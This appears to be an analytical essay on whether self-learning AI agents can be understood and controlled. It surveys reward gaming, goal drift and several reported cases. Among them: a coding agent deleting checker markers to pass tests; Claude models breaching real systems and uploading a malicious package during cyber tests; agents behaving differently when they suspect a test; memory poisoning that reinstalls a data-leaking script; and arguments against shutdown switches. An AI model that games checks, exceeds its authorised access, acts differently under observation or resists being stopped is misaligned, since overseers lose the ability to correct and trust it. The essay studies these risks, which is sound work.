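This is encouraging because it means people can learn at least some of what a machine discovers by itself. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that they learned these particular concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have started to look for stranger moves. The researchers also chose these concepts because they were teachable, so we can't tell from the result how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

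The players learned from examples, and the researchers could not say exactly what the examples of a concept had in common, so this understanding is limited. A safety inspector would want to know what a system will do in a situation nobody has tried, and may not have an expert at world-champion level who can learn how the system behaves from examples.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strong play. The parts of a network that are easiest to interpret may therefore not be the parts that determine its moves.

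### Does reinforcement learning make reasoning harder to read?

Language models that reason in writing seem much easier to understand than AlphaZero, because anyone can read what they write. Reinforcement learning could reduce this advantage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is one example, and the shorthand GPT-6 Astra invented for ARC-AGI-3 may be another.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested the readability of a strong model's reasoning by giving the first part of it to a much weaker model. If the weaker model could then reach the right answer, the strong model had presumably written down the important steps. The researchers compared 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic.

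More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked second to last for usefulness. Its reasoning was concise and may have left out steps the weaker models needed. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate models, ranked first for usefulness, though its reasoning was long and repetitive.

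The 12 models differed in size, design and training data as well as in reinforcement learning, so the study can't show that reinforcement learning made any of them harder to read. A better test would measure one model's reasoning repeatedly during training. Also, reasoning that helps a small language model may not help people.

Readable reasoning can still be misleading. *TRACE* (2026) cites experiments in which models used hints about the right answer but mentioned them in their reasoning less than half the time. These models had also gone through reinforcement learning. In other experiments the paper cites, models could reach the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted their written reasoning, which suggests that they had not relied on all of it.

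For now, written reasoning is more informative than a list of AlphaZero's activations. It is readable largely because the models first learned to write from people. A developer who started training without human text would have no readable language to preserve.

### Would a brain-like network be easier to understand?

Copying the brain helps people understand a network only if they understand the part they copy. V1 is one of the best-understood areas of the cortex, and people can look at a simulated V1 filter and tell which edges it detects. Neuroscientists have no comparable description of the areas involved in planning or language. They have had a map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still can't reliably predict the animal's behaviour from it.

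Researchers can already record every unit in an ordinary neural network, repeat the same experience exactly and switch off any part. A simulated brain would allow all of this too, which would make it much easier to study than a real one.

Some brain-inspired systems are easier to inspect because they store knowledge in separate pieces. Grossberg's fuzzy ARTMAP produces if-then rules, and Monty keeps a separate model of each object, so a person can examine what it has learned about mugs, for example. An engineer could separate knowledge this way without imitating the brain. Both systems also handle much simpler tasks than leading models do, and a list of a million rules might be no easier to understand than a million weights.

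People can often predict what other people will do without knowing anything about neurons, because they have similar senses, needs and experiences. A machine with cortex-like circuits but very different senses, needs and experiences might be much less predictable. Some researchers hope to make AI safer by training it on recordings of brain activity, but in the odd-one-out experiments, training on people's choices alone made models more predictable. In the broadest comparisons, the models became more likely to be uncertain about choices that made people hesitate, and the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

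## Can people control the goals of a self-learning system?

KataGo's goal was clear because winning at Go is easy to define. An agent that learned in homes, laboratories and businesses would have a much vaguer goal, which people would still have to express as a reward, cost or fitness function. Silver, Sutton and LeCun are all optimistic about this, for different reasons. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement learning, but argues that nobody yet knows how to make such a system care about what people want.

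### A reward that people can correct

Silver and Sutton want an agent to pursue goals that adapt to its user, rather than one fixed number. In their sketch, the reward function is a neural network that combines measurements from the world to suit the user's request. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results, and for "improve my fitness", heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent would learn to improve these measurements. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and the reward function would gradually learn from this feedback which measurements to count, and by how much, to increase their satisfaction.

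Silver and Sutton expect self-learning to make an agent safer, because it could notice that its behaviour was causing concern or distress and change course. People could also correct a bad reward function gradually. In one thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern would change the reward long before that. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone exploits a loophole, and they accept that it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

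The last proposed safety benefit is that gaining experience of the physical world takes time. Even a drug designed by a very capable AI system would still need trials, and such delays might slow down a system that was improving itself. The length of the delay depends heavily on the field. AlphaZero learned chess within hours, and an agent that rewrote software could also gather most of its experience at computer speed.

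Silver and Sutton also concede that an agent working towards a distant goal for months gives people fewer chances to intervene. They say an agent that learns from experience could work around malfunctioning hardware, which a fixed system might not. That would be useful if a robot's wheel jammed. But a wheel that someone has locked on purpose is just as much of an obstacle, so the robot would learn to work around that too unless its reward treated the two cases differently.

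### Guardrails inside the planner

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In his architecture, guardrails would be extra costs that designers add to the cost module and the agent cannot change:

cost of a plan = cost of failing at the task + sum of the guardrail costs in the predicted states

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put away a knife. It could swing its arm past a child and finish in 5 seconds, or wait for the child to leave and finish in 12. If each second adds a penalty of 1 and moving a knife close to a person adds 1,000, the totals are 1,005 and 12, so the robot waits.

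The Decoder reports that LeCun has proposed many simple rules of this kind, as well as two much broader guardrails, subservience to humans and empathy. His planner would apply the guardrails to every plan, rather than rely on tendencies picked up in training as an LLM does. He also thinks planning is safer in itself. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk from well-designed systems to that from aircraft, which engineers and regulators have made very safe.

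The knife rule seems workable because the hazard is easy to measure, but a guardrail can only score what the world model predicts. If the model fails to predict that the child will run towards the robot, the dangerous plan gets a penalty score of 5, the lowest, so the robot chooses it.

Empathy is much harder to specify. In a 2022 paper, LeCun suggests that an agent could have a built-in drive to feel "good" when it perceives joy in people nearby (quoted in Byrnes, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). Designers would need a way to detect joy. A detector that responded to smiles might respond equally well to forced smiles or photographs, and the agent could discover this at any point in its life. A better world model wouldn't fix this, because it would make the agent better at pursuing whatever its cost module favours.

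LeCun nevertheless expects people to stay in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that even when AI systems are better than scientists at solving individual problems, "we will still be their boss", and he compares the systems to diligent research assistants. This prediction about how people will use AI assumes that the systems will accept direction.

### Why Sutton prefers cooperation to control

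Sutton treats safety largely as a political matter. In a lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He feared that central authorities would abuse their power or slow everything down, and would stifle cooperation, which he called "the source of all that is good in the world". The abstract of Sutton's *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026, similarly states that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that both need decentralised cooperation.

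Sutton includes alignment in this criticism. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he listed calls to align AI with people's goals alongside calls to pause AI or limit its computing power. He proposes instead that people and machines pursue different goals and cooperate because it benefits them all. He told the audience in Singapore that people should change the world AI systems live in, rather than the AI, so that cooperation becomes "the natural thing to do".

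In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that digital intelligences or augmented humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now. He reasoned that nobody can decide for the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thought it "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that the future go their way, though he wanted change to be voluntary. Patel suggested that people could still teach AI to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, as parents teach their children without planning their careers. Sutton wondered whether any values are universal, but he accepted such general principles as a reasonable aim.

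Sutton's argument conflates a government's control over who may build AI with a householder's ability to make a robot stop. Only the first is central control, and someone who shares Sutton's fear of it can still want robots that stop when told to. A world with many independent developers would have even more need of a reliable way to build such robots.

Cooperation also depends on the balance of power. Byrnes gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have profited from peaceful trade but profited more from killing or enslaving people and taking their property. By contrast, working adults support their pets and frail parents because they care about them, even when they don't profit from it. Sutton's plan could work well while people and AI systems need each other, but if the systems no longer needed people, it would matter whether they cared about them.

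### The fitness assistant and the paint shaker

Byrnes's technical objection begins with specification gaming, as when a cleaning robot covers its camera so that it detects no dirt. In a real case from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

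The same thing could happen to the fitness assistant that Silver and Sutton imagine. Suppose its designers choose this daily reward:

reward = steps ÷ 1,000 + hours of sleep − resting heart rate ÷ 10

The user sleeps 7 hours, has a resting heart rate of 70 and normally takes 3,000 steps a day. The assistant could persuade them to take a 4,000-step walk. Or, in an example from Byrnes, it could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the shaker registers two steps a second, ten hours of shaking adds 72,000 steps.

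| What happens | Steps recorded | Daily reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3,000 | 3 + 7 − 7 = 3 |
| Ordinary day and a real walk | 7,000 | 7 + 7 − 7 = 7 |
| Ordinary day and a shaken step counter | 75,000 | 75 + 7 − 7 = 75 |

The shaker adds 18 times as much reward as the walk. Months of walking might lower the user's resting heart rate to 60, a real improvement in health, but that would add only 1 point a day, as much as the shaker adds in less than nine minutes.

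The designers could count no more than 10,000 steps a day. The shaker would then earn a reward of 10 in only an hour, which is still more than the walk would earn. The designers could also ignore any steps taken with a pulse below 100, but an assistant with access to the user's bank account could pay a jogger to wear the device. Each rule blocks one trick but makes the assistant more likely to use the next best one.

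Silver and Sutton would answer that the user's feedback corrects the reward function, and for a trick this crude it surely would. Feedback would work less well if the user saw only a chart of their steps. They might give the assistant 9 out of 10 for a flattering chart and 6 for nagging them to go out in the rain, which would push the assistant towards flattering charts. Silver has also suggested, on Google DeepMind's podcast, that a system could respond to people's signals of happiness and distress, though he said making this safe would need an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that a powerful enough agent could get more reward by forcing or modifying people to produce the right signals.

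He imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable settings, one for each measurement, and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination is dangerous, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. That premise seems too strong for an assistant that can only send messages, since the worst it could do with a poor reward is flatter or mislead its user. It is more convincing for an agent that can spend money, hire people and copy itself, because such an agent has far more harmful ways to increase the same reward.

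One remedy is to reward only short-term results. An agent that cares about the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to acquire money or power. Google DeepMind researchers have studied a related method called MONA. Byrnes thinks such limits make an agent safer but remove its ability to carry out long-term plans, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Silver and Sutton also hope that agents will discover effective strategies that people don't understand, which the MONA researchers treat as a hazard.

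### When the agent's goal departs from its reward

A perfect reward function wouldn't be enough either. A planning agent needs to judge actions before it takes them, so it relies on its value function, the learned estimate of future reward. The reward function only scores what actually happens. A standard learning rule then corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + γ × estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

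This corrects the agent's estimates for the things it does, but not directly for the things it avoids. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug. Suppose the brain's reward system would score the drug at 10, but the person has learned to value taking it at −50. They refuse it, so they never receive the reward and their estimate stays at −50. Some people with an opioid addiction go further and take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids and in effect changes their reward function to match their values.

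Most people would call these good decisions, but someone who wrote an artificial agent's reward function might be alarmed if the agent avoided the rewarded behaviour and then edited the function.

The drug example is somewhat ambiguous because a value function is supposed to include later rewards. Addiction causes a lot of suffering, so a person who refuses the drug may be estimating their total reward quite accurately. A better example would be someone who turned down a harmless drug that guaranteed lifelong pleasure because they wanted to bring up their children. That person's values would have diverged from anything the reward system could score.

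Game-playing agents show a simpler form of the same problem, goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. The reward function was correct, but the agent could not have learned the difference between "get the coin" and "go right" from the training levels. Moving the coin in a small share of those levels made the mistake much less common.

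Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported another case that year. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that chose the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points.

Continual learning might help with mistakes like these. The CoinRun agent's weights were fixed during the test, whereas an agent that kept learning would find that running right no longer earned a reward and could start to look for the coin. This supports Silver and Sutton's view, but only for mistakes that leave time for a correction. If an agent wrongly places a high value on copying itself to a computer its owners can't reach, the reward function will penalise the error only after the copy has gone.

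### Why repairs might stop working

Engineers already deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For the boat, they might add rewards for passing points along the course. Byrnes calls this cycle "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for some time.

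He thinks it will fail once agents become good enough at planning in the real world. An agent that expected its programmers to change its goals could plan for that, for example by behaving well until it had copied itself elsewhere. Programmers might see some failed attempts at deception first. But if they simply trained the agent until the signs disappeared, they could not tell whether they had removed all of the deception or only the kind they could detect.

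Optimisation can defeat a test even without foresight. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected many examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant in a separate environment and deleting any that reproduced faster than its parent. After a while, reproduction rates started to rise again because the organisms had evolved not to reproduce when given the test's particular inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as those in the main environment. Some organisms evolved to use their faster method only at random, so a share of them passed the test by luck.

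These tiny programs were unaware that anyone was testing them. Ofria had removed every organism that failed the test and kept the rest, regardless of why they passed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is an LLM-based coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own software and keeps versions that do well on programming tests. This raised its success on one set of tests from 20% to 50%. The researchers also used it to reduce the agent's false claims about having used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' checker used to detect those claims. The researchers found out because they had kept a record of every change.

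Both examples show that a system under strong pressure to pass a test can exploit the test's weaknesses, and that the first fix may fail. Neither shows that a self-taught agent would deceive people to protect its goals, and nobody has yet built one capable enough to test that prediction.

A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that developers may have to solve specification gaming to make very capable systems at all. For example, an agent that replaces a program's tests with ones that always pass is not much use to a software company. Byrnes replied that he expected companies to correct such visible cheating with existing methods, but that this would not solve the later problem.

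His theory is therefore hard to check in advance. He and the optimists both expect repairs to improve agents' behaviour for now, but they disagree about whether this will continue once agents can foresee the repairs. The disagreement would matter less if people could examine an agent's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour, but attempts to learn what AlphaZero knows show that this is still far off.

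### What evolution can tell us about AI

Evolution favours people who pass on their genes, yet many people use contraception and eat foods that harm their health. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate how a process that selects for one goal can produce a mind that pursues another. Dupoux and colleagues call a similar danger "alignment hacking". Animals mostly follow internal signals that stand in for reproductive success, such as the urge to explore or play. When these signals no longer suit the animal's surroundings, they can lead to addiction or self-harm, and artificial agents with similar signals could have similar problems.

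Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in posts from 2022 and 2023 that the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution selected genes rather than training individual minds. Those genes build reward circuits and learning rules, and each person then acquires values through experience. People who love ice cream grew up with it, and their reward circuits reinforced eating it. They did not first learn to maximise their number of descendants and then change goals in a modern environment. The closest equivalent in AI would be to train a new network in a new environment with an old reward function, and it would not be surprising if that network learned to do something new. Pope also pointed out that engineers can watch a network and adjust it during training, whereas evolution could not intervene while a person was learning.

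This is a strong objection to using evolution as evidence about ordinary AI training. In a 2025 essay, Byrnes also called evolution a poor analogy for AI training of this kind. But his drug example doesn't depend on evolution, because it compares one person's reward with that same person's values, which depart from it within a single lifetime, and this is the comparison Pope recommends.

Pope's objection is also weaker for some self-learning designs than for LLMs. The outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose would shape an agent's drives only indirectly, much as evolution does, and people could watch very few of the millions of simulated lives. Unlike evolution, people could still choose the environments and examine the most successful agents, so the result need not be as far from what the designers intended as contraception is from the reproduction that evolution selected for. In Sutton's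 and LeCun's designs, people would write the reward or cost directly, so Pope's objection still mostly applies.

### Can a capable agent also be obedient?

Minai thinks the search for complete control is a mistake. He separates the qualities that make an agent safe, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, from those that make it perform well, such as autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning. He argues that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all the performance qualities, because it would constantly meet situations nobody had planned for. An agent without them would keep making bad choices or asking for instructions.

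The same qualities would allow an agent to deceive, disobey and do harm. An attendant who can invent a way to calm a frightened patient can also invent a way to hide a mistake from the patient's family. Minai concludes that better performance must come with less safety, at least in the sense of perfect alignment. He proposes aiming for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" to almost everyone it affects. People should expect about as much from such an agent as they do from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

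An agent with more options has more ways to do harm, as Minai says, but that doesn't mean it must be less obedient. A surgeon has more ways to kill someone than a receptionist does, but that doesn't make the surgeon more likely to try. LLMs also have several of Minai's performance qualities, including versatility and some creativity, although nobody deliberately gave them hunger, self-preservation or other drives. His argument is strongest for self-motivation, because an agent that sets its own goals will sometimes set one that conflicts with an instruction.

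"Almost always" may also be too low a standard for machines. If a million household robots each made 100 decisions a day that affected someone, and 99.99% of these were acceptable, 10,000 a day would still be unacceptable. Different people usually make different mistakes, but robots with the same starting weights could make the same mistake at once. Minai doubts that people could rely on emergency switches to stop such agents, and calls building in these switches "both counterproductive and futile".

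Dupoux and colleagues describe a similar tension in milder terms, writing that the more freedom a system has to explore, the harder it is to guarantee that it stays aligned with its intended goals. They suggest that people may need to audit System M, which decides when and how the agent learns, and be able to restrict it.

System M would be a convenient place to intervene. Since it would stay fixed, inspectors could test it once and rely on the results for longer. They could, for instance, prevent it from turning on exploration near a hot stove. But the agent's knowledge and habits would be in the other two systems, which keep changing, so an inspector could see that the agent had switched from exploring to planning and still not know what it was planning to do.

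### Today's models misbehave too

An LLM that engineers have trained and then frozen should be easier to control than an agent that keeps learning. Byrnes considers today's LLMs safer than the agents Silver and Sutton propose, mainly because of how pretraining works. When the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to produce "a" in that context, so it picks up behaviour directly from people. An agent that learns by acting doesn't copy what it observes like this. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this doesn't make it want to queue, or care whether the man gets any. Byrnes therefore considers an LLM's kindness some evidence of how it will behave in future, but thinks reinforcement learning gradually weakens that evidence.

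In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that required a model to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

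The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

To test whether this belief explained the model's actions, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the run and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model pursued its task recklessly.

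The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. It was much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

These incidents count against LeCun's suggestion that the main danger comes from agents that can't predict what their actions will do. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. It could evidently predict the effect it wanted, but it gave too little weight to the harm.

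These incidents are also a poor match for Byrnes's worst case. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The behaviour was still dangerous, but it does not appear to have been a plot against the people running the exercise. Anthropic also could not confidently attribute it to reinforcement learning. The company found biased reasoning in transcripts from that phase, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it identified no single root cause.

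The debugging loop partly worked. In a simulated version of one such test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. One of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the model's claims about a simulation were persuasive.

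In the replication of the PyPI incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the lower rates mean for the real world. If a model behaves differently when it believes it is in a test, repeatedly testing and repairing it may improve its behaviour mostly in tests, as happened with Ofria's organisms.

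Anthropic could at least rerun the models involved, because their weights had not changed since the incidents. With an agent that learned from every step, investigators would need a saved copy from each moment they wanted to examine. A fix tested on one of those copies might not work on the agent still running.

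## Does good behaviour last when a system keeps learning?

If an agent keeps learning after release, its pre-release safety tests measure only its starting behaviour. A household robot might pass every safety test at the factory and still pick up dangerous habits over two years with a family that praises it for working fast.

Minai warns that experience could erase an agent's "factory settings" for good behaviour, either by diluting them or by leading the agent to drop them deliberately. He expects the agent's values to emerge from its interactions with a complex world and to change as it learns, perhaps over a life much longer than a person's. This is partly why he argues for settling for bounded alignment. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes also expects open-ended learning to bring severe alignment problems of its own.

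Others think it is a mistake to stop the learning after release. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that conditions keep changing, so training an agent thoroughly and then fixing its weights "only delays" the problem. The argument applies to agents that still receive a reward signal in use, since that signal can reveal poor performance.

What people want from a system changes too. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) gives new regulations, shifting cultural norms and newly discovered faults as reasons to keep correcting a model. It describes a training goal that, slightly simplified, minimises:

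error on current preferences + λ × departure from previously approved behaviour

A large λ protects old mistakes along with good habits. With a small λ, people can correct mistakes quickly, but bad feedback can also undo good habits. Whether good behaviour lasts therefore depends heavily on what the new feedback rewards.

### Drift through changed weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested LLM agents that improve themselves. They separately examined changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the steps by which one or more agents handle a task). They call harmful drift in any of these "misevolution".

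The study tested how a model's safety changes when its weights are updated through Absolute-Zero, a method in which the model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. Every model compared gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after this training. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero. Some of these models had only gone through pretraining, so they had little safety training to lose, and a carefully aligned product might decline less.

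Another agent, SEAgent, learned to use a computer by practising tasks based on its recent failures. Before practising, it had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. Shao and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that existing remedies for forgetting mostly aim to preserve skills, not alignment, so they may not be enough.

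Narrow training can also change behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested a hitman to someone fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

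The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

Later work makes the effect look less alarming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied 12 open models and found that stopping training early could eliminate it while keeping an average of 93% of performance on the trained task. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. They also found that the rapid cures others had reported largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

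Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a small update can have wide effects, but not that most updates do. The researchers also chose the harmful examples on purpose, whereas a self-learning agent would have to come across similar ones by itself. But ending the training early is a remedy only when engineers run a training phase and watch it, and an agent that learns throughout its life has no such phase.

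Screening a system's training data may not be enough to keep it well behaved. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. An agent that learned from its own outputs might reinforce a fault that nobody could find by reading those outputs.

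### Drift through stored notes

Most experiments on self-updating agents keep the weights fixed and let the agent save notes, past attempts or reusable procedures. People can read and delete these records more easily than they can edit weights, but the records can still change the agent's behaviour a great deal.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent fix software bugs for three rounds and write down what worked. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With its notes in context, it refused 54.4%. When the researchers told it to treat the notes as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9%.

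They also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience of harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe. They let agents built on seven models collect this experience on websites or in a simulated household, then gave them harmful requests. As a control, they replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that five of the agents carried out.

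| Model | No experience | Saved experience | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control shows that a longer prompt was not the main cause. The saved experience described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them, which apparently made the agents more inclined to act. Retrieving more of it made them less safe, and none returned to its original level of safety as learning continued. When the researchers added records of refusals, the agents did less harm but also refused harmless requests.

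Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that experience can push an agent past a point where it abandons its trained behaviour. In one test, they trained a small model to use a programming tool on mathematics problems, then let it gain experience with easy ones. They subtracted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. They gave 1.2 points for a correct answer to an easy problem and 5 for a correct answer to a hard one.

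On an easy problem that the model can solve either way, it earns 0.5 with the tool and 1 without it, so it should skip the tool. If the tool raises its chance of solving a hard problem from 40% to 60%, it can expect 5 × 0.6 − 0.7 = 2.3 with the tool and 5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.8 without it, so it should use the tool. But the model carried the habit of skipping the tool over from easy problems to hard ones. After five rounds with its history in the prompt, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%.

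The decline was fairly steady, so "tipping" seems too strong a word for this test. The model had also learned a poor habit, which is different from a harmful goal.

The researchers' collusion game is closer to a real tipping point. They ran it with groups of eight agents built on the same model, and for some groups they first trained that model not to collude. In each round, every agent chose whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's money grew, by 20% in one version. If too few did, the colluders lost money. In one run that needed four colluders, the number rose from five to seven to eight as the agents saw that colluding made money.

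When collusion required six or eight agents, early attempts mostly failed and collusion often fell almost to zero by the third round. Learning from results therefore strengthened good behaviour where breaking the rule was not rewarded. This supports the case for continued learning but also shows its weakness, because the agents learned to collude just as readily when the game rewarded it.

Malicious instructions can also keep affecting an agent after the conversation in which it received them. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone innocently asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. The researchers mixed malicious tasks like this with ordinary ones and tested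 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe procedures, and 15 later caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistants a series of everyday jobs, let them update their instructions, memory or tools, and then tested them on new jobs. None of the tasks was malicious. The assistants that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while identical assistants without the updates failed none. However, the researchers had searched for tests that would separate the two groups. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the failure rates were 32% with the updates and 24% without, and the search may have inflated even this gap. The updates also raised the share of test tasks the assistants completed from 35.7% to 47.2%.

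Shao and colleagues' results for tools are harder to interpret. Eight models created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of test cases, but the study didn't compare them with agents that didn't save tools, so this may be ordinary careless programming. Their workflow result is clearer. After they used software to optimise the steps of a coding system for performance, the rate at which it refused requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them, tending to favour the most detailed attempt, which could be the most harmful one if the request was harmful.

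### Testing, limiting and undoing what an agent learns

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning. It recommends testing agents repeatedly over time.

The timing of tests matters because an agent that keeps learning can start behaving badly between them. The researchers tested the customer-service agent every 10 rounds, so they saw the change soon after it happened. If they had tested it only at rounds 50 and 100, it would have handed out bad refunds for about 40 rounds before they noticed. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each update before it takes effect. The test has to cover the whole agent, because Zhao's group showed that notes that are harmless individually can make an agent less safe when combined. Testing every update is practical for an agent that updates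 its notes once a day, but not for one whose weights change every second.

People can also monitor an agent between tests. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful responses, while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only when asked, and a fault like that may never show up in the agent's reasoning.

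Limits on what an agent may save can help too. Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve checks each procedure when the agent writes it and again when it is retrieved. SafeEvolve can delete or narrow an unsafe step but cannot add anything. In tests on one agent, it reduced the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, although it sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed.

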